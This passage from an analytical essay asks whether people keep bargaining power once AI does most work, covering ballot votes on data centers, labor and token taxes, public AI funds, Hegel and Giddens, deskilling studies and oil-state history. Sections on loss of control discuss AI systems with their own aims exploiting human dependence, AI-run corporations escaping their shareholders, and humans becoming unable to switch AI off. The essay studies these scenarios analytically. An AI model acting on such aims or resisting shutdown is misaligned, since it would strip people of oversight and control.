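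Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of large developments. Nine of the 41 measures were not binding, which somewhat weakens the result.

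Most of these votes seem to have started with residents. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, counted 38 measures planned for the year as of September and found that citizens' petitions had put 31 of them on the ballot.

Voters also punished officials. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how residents of Piqua, Ohio, recalled their mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed a data center Meta planned there. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a moratorium. In September, six weeks before the election, Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits, perhaps because he anticipated the backlash.

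The voters exercised real counter-power by withholding the permission to build that the companies needed, not by refusing to work. A company that is refused by one town can try another, but other sites may be getting scarcer. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45 percent of the country's planned capacity.

The votes are weaker evidence about a future in which nobody needs people. Most of the voters had jobs and paid taxes, and the officials they were choosing still relied on their labor and taxes. The voters could also count on human clerks, judges and police to carry out the result. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the outcome to anger over utility costs and pollution, so the voters were not mainly trying to keep control over AI.

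In Trenton, Ohio, a public vote conflicted with a developer's property claim. About 80 percent of voters approved a ban on data centers that need more than 25 megawatts of power. Prologis, a real estate developer, was already building one designed for 250 megawatts. Giella (2026) reports in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* that Prologis sued the city nine days after the vote, arguing that it had a vested right to finish because the city had issued its permits and it had spent more than $42 million. The city says it will defend the ban. On the day Prologis sued, the planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data center because the developers had applied before the city tightened its rules.

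Defenders of the fourth view usually want both votes and property to be secure, but the two protect different people. Someone who lives on AI shares would want Prologis to win, so that a majority could not wipe out an investment, while someone who owns nothing would want the town to win. If ownership became much more concentrated, strong property rights would mostly protect the few owners from whom everyone else needed protection.

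### Who would enforce the rights

Rights also need someone to enforce them. If a government stops paying a pension, the pensioner can sue, but she will be paid only if a judge rules in her favor and officials obey the ruling. The main objection to the fourth view is that people who can enforce a right do so only while they have a reason to, and that this reason may disappear once labor is no longer needed.

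According to this objection, pensioners and children are safe today because they have ties to people whose labor is needed. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger workers, who have elderly parents, expect to grow old themselves, and could stop the economy. Closing the schools would also anger workers, and would leave the government short of labor later. If AI did all the work, everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and no one could strike on anyone else's behalf.

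The treatment of people without such allies gives the objection some support. In the first half of the twentieth century, many American states confined people they labeled mentally defective and sterilized tens of thousands of them. The Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization in 1927. The victims were citizens with constitutional rights, but few influential people would insist on those rights.

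Disabled Americans later won strong legal protection, most notably in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, although employers and officials had no new need for their labor. Their protests helped, as did parents, lawyers and legislators who thought the old treatment was wrong. Conscience can therefore move people with power, though here the people it moved also had to win votes from workers and taxpayers.

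Defenders can also point out that institutions often outlast the balance of power that produced them. Most judges enforce contracts without first working out what they stand to gain. Many British aristocrats kept their estates long after they had lost control of Parliament, and the royal family is still very rich. But French and Russian aristocrats who lost power also lost much of their property, and many were killed, so the habit of respecting property does not always protect owners who lose power.

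AI might even make rights easier to enforce. A human police officer needs a reason to protect a stranger's house, if only a salary. Police robots built to obey the courts would protect people nobody needed just as well as they protected everyone else. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but whether it holds depends on who can change the robots' rules, as with the army software that Drago and Laine describe.

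### Mutual guarantees among owners

Owners may also have a selfish reason to respect one another's property. Suppose ten owners each hold 10 percent of the economy and of its robot guards. Nine of them could seize the tenth owner's share and divide it equally, which would raise each of their holdings to about 11 percent. But for that small gain, they would give up the rule that protected their original 10 percent, and each would have to worry about being the next victim. They could reasonably decide to defend the tenth owner instead.

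In Hanson's version of this argument, if the robots relied on property rights to trade and settle disputes with one another, they would have reason not to undermine those rights by robbing people.

Mutual guarantees of property work less well for people who are easy to single out and exclude. American slaveholders defended one another's property while denying enslaved people any of their own. The settlers in Wright's example took Native Americans' land but had courts to settle land disputes among themselves. Large owners might similarly agree to cancel every holding below a certain size, or every holding that had come from the government, without feeling less safe themselves. Small owners would be safer if they held the same shares as the rich, in the same registers and under the same laws, because a court could not easily void their shares without casting doubt on those of the rich.

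### Taxing wages as they shrink

Governments could give people an income, or buy them shares, while voters still have the leverage to demand it. At present they would have to pay for much of this by taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labor could ever raise, as a share of everything the economy produces:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

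Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labor's share, and ε measures how much people cut back their work when a tax lowers their take-home pay. The formula holds the capital stock and any consumption tax fixed. Korinek and Lockwood give no value for ε in this formula, so 0.5 is an illustrative value.

With labor's share at two-thirds, roughly where it is now, the most a labor tax could raise is 0.667 ÷ 1.333, or 50 percent of output. That would take a tax rate of 75 percent, at which people would work half as much as they would untaxed. If labor's share fell to 10 percent, the maximum would be 0.1 ÷ 1.05, or about 9.5 percent of output. American governments now collect about 25 percent of output from all taxes. On these assumptions, no labor tax could raise that much if labor's share fell below about 29 percent. With labor's share at 10 percent, the economy might be so much larger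 that 9.5 percent of it would be more money than governments collect today, but the tax would still not apply to most income.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting to taxes on consumption, which also reach people who live on capital. Raising all of America's current tax revenue this way would require a tax of about 37.5 percent on purchases. But the tax would not make the government need people who had lost their jobs. If the government paid a former bookkeeper $30,000 a year and she spent it all, she would get about $21,800 of goods and the government would get back about $8,200 of its own money.

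Consumption taxes would fail if a few owners already had everything they wanted and their AI systems reinvested nearly all the proceeds. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent. The model assumes that the government wants to maximize human welfare and can collect the tax. Both assumptions would be doubtful if the government no longer needed the people meant to receive the money.

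### The token tax

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a consumption tax aimed at AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models process and generate, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. With a token tax of 10 percent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply to use by final consumers but not by businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. AI companies with revenue below some threshold would also be exempt.

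AI companies could evade the tax by underreporting tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez therefore want the cloud companies that run the models to check the figures in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own records, without access to the inside of the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax its oil industry.
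3. If that fails too, outside auditors get access to the process by which the model generated the text.

Researchers have not solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now the tax would depend on the third. Companies are likely to resist that stage because it exposes their trade secrets. A business could also avoid the whole system by running a freely available model on its own computers.

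Governments would collect the tax where the customer is, so countries without AI companies of their own would get some of the revenue. But the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and it could do so again. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy law.

The exemption for businesses is a more basic limit. Irwin, Wu and Barez present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers. Yet a company that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would be exempt. Korinek and Lockwood would accept this because they want to tax final consumption, but such a tax does little to protect the bookkeepers' jobs.

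Several American politicians and executives have also suggested token taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the investor Mark Cuban's suggestion of a federal charge per token. It also reports the objections of Dave Friedman, who points out that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, and that the price of a token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A fixed charge would therefore soon be either crushing or trivial. Irwin, Wu and Barez avoid this problem by proposing a percentage of the bill. But this weakens their claim that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computation, because the revenue from a thousand tokens would fall whenever their price did.

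Irwin, Wu and Barez connect a token tax to Giddens by citing *The Constitution of Society* for the idea that governments and economies respond to people because people drive economic and social progress. Their claim is narrower than Giddens's claim about dependence and closer to Emerson's. They conclude that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, which they say has happened in oil states. But the tax would increase the government's dependence on AI companies but not on citizens. A later government could keep collecting it and stop paying people anything.

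### Shared ownership

Owning part of the AI industry would give people a claim on its profits that did not depend on a yearly budget. Korinek and Lockwood see this as a kind of insurance, because shares would pay little if AI fell short of expectations and a lot if it replaced most workers. They discuss public funds that hold shares, voluntary promises by AI companies to give away exceptional profits, and "Universal Basic Capital", in which each person owns shares directly. Governments could also collect a tax in shares instead of money, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers.

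Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious American proposal on June 18, 2026. According to a press release from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the bill would give the public half of the largest AI companies. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reports, and Sanders expects the fund to pay every American $1,000 a year. That matches a 5 percent dividend on $7 trillion, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 each. Nobody could live on that amount, and paying everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund of about $136 trillion.

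*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which 69 percent of respondents supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund.

Under the bill, seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would run the fund. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns of their sweeping influence over the AI sector and the wider economy. The public could benefit from that influence as long as elections worked. But citizens could direct the commissioners only through the president and the Senate, so the fund would give citizens little extra power if their votes stopped mattering, and a president who wanted to ignore them could gain control of half the AI industry through the fund.

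Giving people their own AI shares would avoid this concentration, but they might sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A law could forbid these sales, but the shares would then differ from those that rich people held, and a later government could more easily cancel them without cancelling the rest.

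AI companies have also shown interest in public ownership. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people with no other investments. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it restrained that company. Citizens who received the dividends would lose money too. Residents of a town like Piqua might find it harder to vote against a data center that paid them every year.

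## The view that humans become dependent on AI and no one gains control

On the last of the five views, everyone who relies on AI, including the owners and ministers who give it orders, is heading toward dependence on it, like a town that lives on payments from a data center and cannot afford to close it. They would hand over more and more decisions until they could neither direct AI nor do without it, and nobody else would gain the control they had lost.

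Giddens's claim seems to point to a different result. If all dependence gives subordinates some hold over their superiors, then people who depend on AI should be giving it some hold over them. This follows only if AI can be a party to that kind of relation.

### Hegel's master and servant

The idea that masters come to depend on their servants is much older than AI. In *The Nation-State and Violence*, Giddens connects the dialectic of control with the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who described a master and a servant in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Hegel's story begins with two people who each want the other to acknowledge them as free and independent. They fight until one gives in because he fears death, and he becomes the servant of the other.

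The master wins the acknowledgment he wanted, but it is worth little to him because it comes from someone he regards as a mere dependent. He has also stopped dealing with the world directly, since the servant works on things and the master only consumes them. Through his work, the servant discovers that he can shape the world and that he has a mind of his own. Hegel thought this brought the servant closer to real independence than the master was.

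Giddens rejected Hegel's idea that history moves toward a goal, and kept only the point that the oppressed have some autonomy.

Hegel's master depends on the servant for both goods and acknowledgment. An owner could depend on AI for goods, but its praise would be worth even less to him than a servant's if the AI were not conscious. The servant's half of the story is harder to apply, because Hegel's servant has to fear for his life before his work can free him, and an AI system might do all the work without fear or any sense of itself. The story therefore supports the prediction that masters become dependent more than the prediction that their servants become free.

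The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses it in roughly this way in a 2015 article, *The tragedy of the master*. He argues, in reply to old warnings that robots will enslave people, that the main problem is that people remain masters. Automation threatens to make them vulnerable, alienated, and even automated themselves.

Coeckelbergh does not think that supervising a machine ends this dependence. He defines work as mixing one's labor with nature, which includes repairing an automatic system but not merely monitoring it. The difference matters in practice because a person who can repair a machine has some idea of how to manage when it fails. He also questions thinking about technology in terms of masters and slaves, and finds those terms useful mainly for drawing attention to relations between people. An owner who depends heavily on machines may still have great power over the people those machines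 replaced.

### Whether AI can be a party to the relation

People depend on many things that have no power over them. A city cannot survive without its reservoir, but the power this creates belongs to whoever controls the valves, because the reservoir itself cannot threaten to withhold water.

For Giddens, subordinates gain influence by knowing how to use the resources their position gives them, so AI could gain influence this way only if it were an agent with some knowledge of its situation. His remarks leave open whether it could be one. In 1985 he said that some agents are not human, but he did not explain which ones he meant. A year earlier, in *The Constitution of Society*, he had distinguished the knowledge of human agents from the coded programs found in nature. He was presumably thinking of genes, but the distinction would also have excluded the software of his time. It less clearly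 excludes AI systems, which learn most of what they do instead of following steps that a programmer wrote.

Gibbs, Kirkwood and colleagues (2021), in *Negotiating Agency and Control*, compared AI with two of Giddens's criteria for agency. Knowledgeability is knowing what one does and why, and reflexive monitoring is keeping track of one's actions and their setting. They thought AI partly met both criteria. Uber's software used customer ratings, locations and trip times to manage drivers, but it could not give reasons for what it did. They did not think this disqualified the software, because Giddens held that people also rely more on practical know-how than on reasons they can state.

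Some of this is out of date. AI agents now change their plans when something fails and give reasons when asked, although those reasons may not be what produced the decision. They come closer to Giddens's criteria than the systems Gibbs and colleagues had in mind.

Gibbs and colleagues extend the dialectic of control to people and machines, but many of their examples are about people influencing other people through machines. When Uber's software could not determine whether a driver's selfie matched his profile picture, it sent both pictures to a hidden worker, who had about 30 seconds to decide. The company needed that worker's judgment, so the worker had a little power over the company, while the software had no power over either of them.

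*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) offers a test for whether an AI system itself holds power. A system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect that person, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. If its designers or operators control it, the power is theirs. For example, an image generator that refuses to draw a celebrity is applying a rule the company made, unlike a worker who refuses an order. Lazar describes the generator's refusal as the company using the model to govern its users. But he thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise some power over their users.

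In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and count some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. They point out that we treat businesses as actors without supposing they have human qualities.

The comparison helps, but businesses bargain because the people in them want something. An AI system whose only aim was to carry out its orders could be indispensable and never take advantage of it. A system that had aims of its own, or that pursued a badly chosen goal, could exploit people's dependence on it. The relation would then reverse, much as in Hegel's story, and it would be wrong to say that no one had gained control.

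Machines can also gain influence over people without doing anything to get it. *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* describes soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. The robots affect what the soldiers do only because the soldiers care about them.

### Power that nobody gains

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. In one of their examples, a farmer with a great harvest goes hungry because he cannot cook, though nobody has taken anything from him. By this definition, AI could reduce people's control just by disrupting things they rely on.

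Whether power can disappear depends on how we conceive of it. In a constant-sum conception, the total is fixed and one party's loss is always another's gain. Votes on a committee of ten work this way because a faction can gain a vote only if somebody else loses one. In a variable-sum conception, the total can grow or shrink. Talcott Parsons defended the variable-sum conception in 1963 and compared power to money, which banks can create by lending. In a 1968 essay, Giddens agreed that power was not a fixed quantity but complained that Parsons had overlooked that people exercise it over someone.

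Giddens relied on the variable-sum conception in his history of the state. He called castles, cities, firms and modern states "power containers" because they generate power by concentrating people, materials and information. A modern government can do far more than a medieval king could, and it did not take all of that extra power from others.

If people can create power by organizing themselves, they can also lose it without anyone else gaining it. When a bridge between two towns collapses, people in both towns can do less than before. Emerson's theory also allows for this, because when two parties stop needing each other, each loses power over the other.

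### A race that both sides lose

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could cause humans to lose control. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind rivals that allow it, so they give in one after another, though none set out to surrender authority.

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100 a year in profit. Each can leave its important decisions to its managers or hand them over to AI, which decides faster. If only one firm hands them over, it wins 80 of the 100. Suppose also that each firm's owners value being able to understand and change its decisions at 20 a year, and that handing the decisions over reduces this value to 5.

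| What the firms do | Profit (A, B) | Value of control (A, B) | Total (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rely on managers | 50, 50 | 20, 20 | 70, 70 |
| Only A hands over | 80, 20 | 5, 20 | 85, 40 |
| Both hand over | 50, 50 | 5, 5 | 55, 55 |

Firm A does better by handing over its decisions whatever B does. It gets 85 instead of 70 if B relies on managers, and 55 instead of 40 if B does not. B is in the same position, so both hand over their decisions and each gets 55 instead of 70. Profit in this example is constant-sum, because it always adds up to 100, but control is variable-sum, because the total falls from 40 to 10 and no one gains the missing 30.

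The result depends on the numbers. Handing over raises a firm's profit by 30 and takes away control that its owners value at 15. If they valued that control at more than 30, neither firm would hand over. AI might also make both firms more productive. If each earned more than 65 after both had handed over, the owners would be better off than at the start, even with less control.

Rival states have similar incentives and fewer ways to enforce an agreement. If one army's AI can choose and hit a target in seconds, an army that waits for an officer to approve each shot may lose. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government could not remove AI from its armed forces without endangering the country.

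They also explain why the process might be hard to reverse. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up. People first let it write emails and eventually let it run whole supply chains, losing the skills they would need to take the work back.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI ends up with effective control, whereas on the view discussed here no one does. A system can make decisions without controlling their consequences. On May 6, 2010, automated trading programs helped push American share prices down by several percent within minutes, before most prices recovered. The programs made many of the trades, but a crash was not the goal of the programs or their owners. An economy full of AI systems reacting to one another might behave like this. If the systems learned to coordinate, the conclusion that AI has control would be closer to the truth.

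### Who the superior would be

Giddens's claim is about the relation between a superior and a subordinate. If humanity as a whole is the subordinate, it is hard to say who the superior would be. It cannot be the owners of AI, because they are part of humanity. If they stay in control, some people have lost power to other people, as has happened many times before.

AI systems could be the superior if they had their own aims and nobody could effectively control them. Institutions could perhaps be the superior too, since Giddens allowed groups and institutions to be parties to the relation. A corporation run by AI might keep pursuing profit after its shareholders could no longer direct it, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

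Competition itself is a poor candidate for the superior. Lazar considers whether social structures, such as networks of roles and incentives, have power over people. He decides to use "power" only for agents, because other concepts can describe how structures affect people's prospects. On that usage, the two firms in the table have no superior, though both are worse off than they need to be.

According to Chin and colleagues, Bales distinguishes three ways AI could affect people's power. It could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Of the three, only domination clearly requires a superior.

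The dialectic of control would not apply without a superior, so the case would not refute Giddens. People would still have a practical problem, because strikers need someone who can grant their demands. If employees persuaded only firm A to put its managers back in charge, it would lose 30 in profit to firm B. The employees would have to persuade both firms at once, or a government with authority over both.

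In another way, people would be better placed than under a ruler, because nobody would have much reason to defend the arrangement. Both firms in the table would gain 15 from a rule that made them rely on managers, as long as it bound them equally. A ruler who profits from other people's weakness would not have that reason to agree to a change.

### Studies of skill loss

If dependence on AI reinforces itself, people should get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

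*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues, published that year in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The study covered only colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

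This is a large drop for three months, and AI may not have caused all of it. The earlier and later patients differed somewhat. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this, but Zhou suspects that some of the difference remained. The study also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also thought that other factors might have influenced the result.

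A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

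| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. They seem to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but the improvement almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed.

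The trial could have missed a small decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after AI as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted figure for adenomas in Poland was 0.69, so a loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though one study counted polyps and the other adenomas, and they used different AI systems. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems right.

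Doctors can also lose control of a decision even when their skills are intact. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced rated only 19.8 percent correctly when it was wrong. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use have. In a different experiment, bad advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so some of the effect is a general tendency to trust advisers.

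Doctors sometimes trust AI too little. Sánchez also reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76 percent for those who could consult GPT-4, now an old model, and 74 percent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. A hospital could conclude from such results that it should leave doctors out, since they may accept bad advice and ignore good advice.

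All these studies are about individual doctors. Companies and governments could become dependent even if nobody's skills faded, for example by dismissing the staff who knew how to do the work.

### Switching AI off

Owners can switch an AI system off or replace it. A company that dislikes one system can buy another, usually much more easily than it could replace its workforce. By Emerson's reasoning, a system with close substitutes has little power over its users. This is a strong argument against the idea that any particular AI system will gain counter-power just because people rely on it.

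It is a weaker argument against dependence on AI in general, because a company that replaces one system with another relies on AI as much as before. Giving up AI altogether may also do more harm over time. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 colonoscopy trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without it. Switching off the AI would therefore lower the detection rate by 8 percentage points. The drop would be 14 points if the doctors' unaided performance had meanwhile fallen by 6 points, as in Poland, but still 8 if their skills had held up, as in Norway.

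Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which people could shut down but depend on too much to do so. The comparison also supports the opposing view, since hardly anyone thinks the grid is in charge of us. Engineers can disconnect and repair part of it while the rest keeps running. Owners could do the same with AI as long as enough people understood its parts.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think that states could sabotage a rival's AI projects fairly easily, through cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. If so, humans could still disable AI, and even a powerful state would have to worry about losing its systems. But a government that destroyed its rival's data centers would still depend on its own.

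Gibbs and colleagues argue that AI systems do not exist outside human control, because people continually produce and reproduce them through their actions. That may be true, but it does not show that anyone can direct the result. Markets consist entirely of people's buying and selling, yet traders cannot stop a crash just by wanting it to stop.

People are more likely to be able to switch off a machine if they practice working without it. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken their skills. Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI, and companies could practice running without it for a day. Each exercise would cost money and might never prove useful, so a firm competing closely with a rival would be tempted to stop.

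## What happened when rulers needed their subjects less

No ruler has ever managed without people, so there is no direct historical evidence of what would happen if AI replaced everyone. But rulers and employers have often come to need particular groups less, and some never needed the people they ruled. If counter-power depends on being needed, those groups should have had little of it. If rights and property can replace labor as a source of counter-power, groups that secured them in time should have done better.

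### Coal miners and oil workers

By the late nineteenth century, industrial cities ran on coal that came from a few coalfields along a few railways and canals. Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, argues that this gave miners, railwaymen and dockers a power no workers had had before, because they could cut off a country's energy at a handful of points. Miners were also hard to supervise, because they usually worked in pairs on their own section of the seam and decided where to cut and how much coal to leave to hold up the roof. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike at about three times the average rate for major industries.

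Strikes in the German coalfields in 1889 led Kaiser Wilhelm II to abandon Bismarck's hard line and support labor reforms. Mackenzie King, a labor expert whom the Rockefellers hired after a massacre of strikers at one of their mines, warned in 1918 that stopping the mines and railways could paralyze a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. Mitchell thinks fear of such strikes helped push industrialists to accept welfare programs and votes for everyone.

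Oil took fewer workers than coal to supply the same energy. It rose to the surface under its own pressure, the men who handled it worked above ground where managers could see them, and pipelines and pumps did much of the work that railwaymen had done for coal. If a strike closed one oilfield, companies could send tankers to another, whereas a coal strike at a main junction blocked everything beyond it. After the Second World War, American planners helped convert Western Europe from coal to Middle Eastern oil, and Mitchell reports that they justified the steel and aid money partly by the need to weaken Europe's miners.

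Oil workers tried to use the leverage they had. In 1948, Iraqi strikers shut down K3, the pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk split into branches to Haifa and Tripoli. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. In 1956, Saudi oil workers called a general strike for a constitution and the right to form unions. The American-owned oil company identified the leaders to the Saudi security forces, who imprisoned or deported them. Armed force contributed at least as much to these defeats as the properties of oil did.

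The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz disputes Mitchell's account, as Dunlap (2025) explains in a review of Fressoz's book *More and More and More*. Fressoz says that Mitchell compares coal and oil at different stages of their histories and neglects the international coal trade, which was still larger than the oil trade in the 1950s. He argues that the miners were defeated by the army, layoffs and foreign coal, not by oil. Mitchell discusses the coal trade but stresses that countries exported only about 15 percent of their coal, compared with 60 to 80 percent of their oil. Both men could be right about the figures, because the world produced so much coal that even a small share of it could exceed the oil trade. Fressoz's objection weakens the claim that oil in particular broke the miners' power, but foreign coal was also a substitute and reduced striking miners' leverage in the same way.

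The British miners' strikes of 1974 and 1984 show how much substitutes matter. In early 1974 oil cost about four times as much as it had the previous autumn, so power stations could not cheaply burn it instead of coal. The miners' strike led the prime minister, Edward Heath, to call an election, which he lost. Before the 1984 strike, Margaret Thatcher's government built up large stocks of coal. Power stations also burned much more oil during the strike, and the miners went back after a year without an agreement. The police were also better prepared than in 1974, and many miners kept working, but the miners' capacity to act had declined much less than what they achieved by striking.

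Iran is the hardest case for Mitchell. *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) argues that the physical properties of oil could not have prevented workers from organizing there, because the oil strikes of 1978 and 1979 were so large and so important to the revolution. According to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, oil workers were only 2.3 percent of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 4.5 percent including subcontractors' employees. By early January 1979, the country needed almost four times as much fuel as it was producing, and even the army was running short. More than 6,000 strikers quit when officials threatened to dismiss them, and the monarchy fell in February.

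Tankers could bring Iran's foreign customers oil from elsewhere, but the shah still depended on Iran's own wells for income and fuel. So a small workforce can have enormous power over a ruler who cannot replace it, like the engineers who alone could run a power grid. The oil workers had less say in what came next. They had strong local committees but no independent national organization, and Ayatollah Khomeini's allies set up a committee that gradually took control of the strikes. After the revolution, the new authorities repressed and dissolved the workers' councils.

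In Western Europe, the miners lost most of the power they had gained from being able to withhold their labor, but they kept their votes and legal rights. Welfare states even grew while oil was replacing coal. This is some evidence that rights can outlast the leverage that helped win them. But the miners still had allies among the electricians, drivers, nurses and millions of others whose work governments needed. If AI did all the work, there would be no such allies.

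### Oil money and dictatorship

With oil, a government can do without taxpayers as well as coal miners. A ruler who sells oil abroad can pay the army and the civil service without taxing anyone at home, which is why Drago and Laine compare a government funded by AI companies to an oil state. Political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether oil makes governments less democratic.

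Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared the democracy scores of 113 countries, on a scale from 0 to 10, between 1971 and 1997. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This is consistent with the idea that rulers' need for their subjects affects democracy, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports. But farm exports also send less money directly to the state, so the comparison cannot separate the need for workers from the need for taxes.

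Ross considers several ways in which oil might have this effect:

- Governments tax people less, so people demand less of a say.
- Governments spend more on patronage, which buys off discontent.
- They spend more on police and soldiers.
- Growth that comes from oil does not bring the education and new kinds of work that tend to make people press for democracy.

Only the first of these directly concerns a government that no longer needs its people's money. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubted that this first one applied to the Middle East, where he found little evidence that taxation had ever led people to demand representation. Rulers' use of patronage and policing even suggests that subjects keep some power to disrupt.

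Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding in 2011. They thought oil countries might be undemocratic for reasons that had nothing to do with oil, such as their history, so they compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 onward. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, 19 seemed to become more so, and 26 had no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse. Ross himself had already noted in 2001 that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for fixed differences between countries.

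Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that Haber and Menaldo averaged across two very different periods. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also took much of the profit. Then governments nationalized their oil industries or forced better terms on the companies, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil became democratic more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries with more than $500 of oil per person count as oil producers.

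Andersen and Ross also point out that studying only the oil countries cannot reveal how oil affected them. These countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world changed much more. Their progress therefore does not show that oil was harmless, because they might have democratized faster without it.

Andersen and Ross's reply seems right about the timing, and it still holds when they allow for fixed differences between countries. The size of the effect is much less certain. If oil began to matter in 1980, a rise of $2,618 in a country's yearly oil income per person lowered its democracy score by about one point out of 100 within five years. If it began to matter in 1984, the fall was 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalization was the cause. Even on their more favorable assumptions, oil explains about 4.5 percent of the variation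 in democracy within authoritarian oil states.

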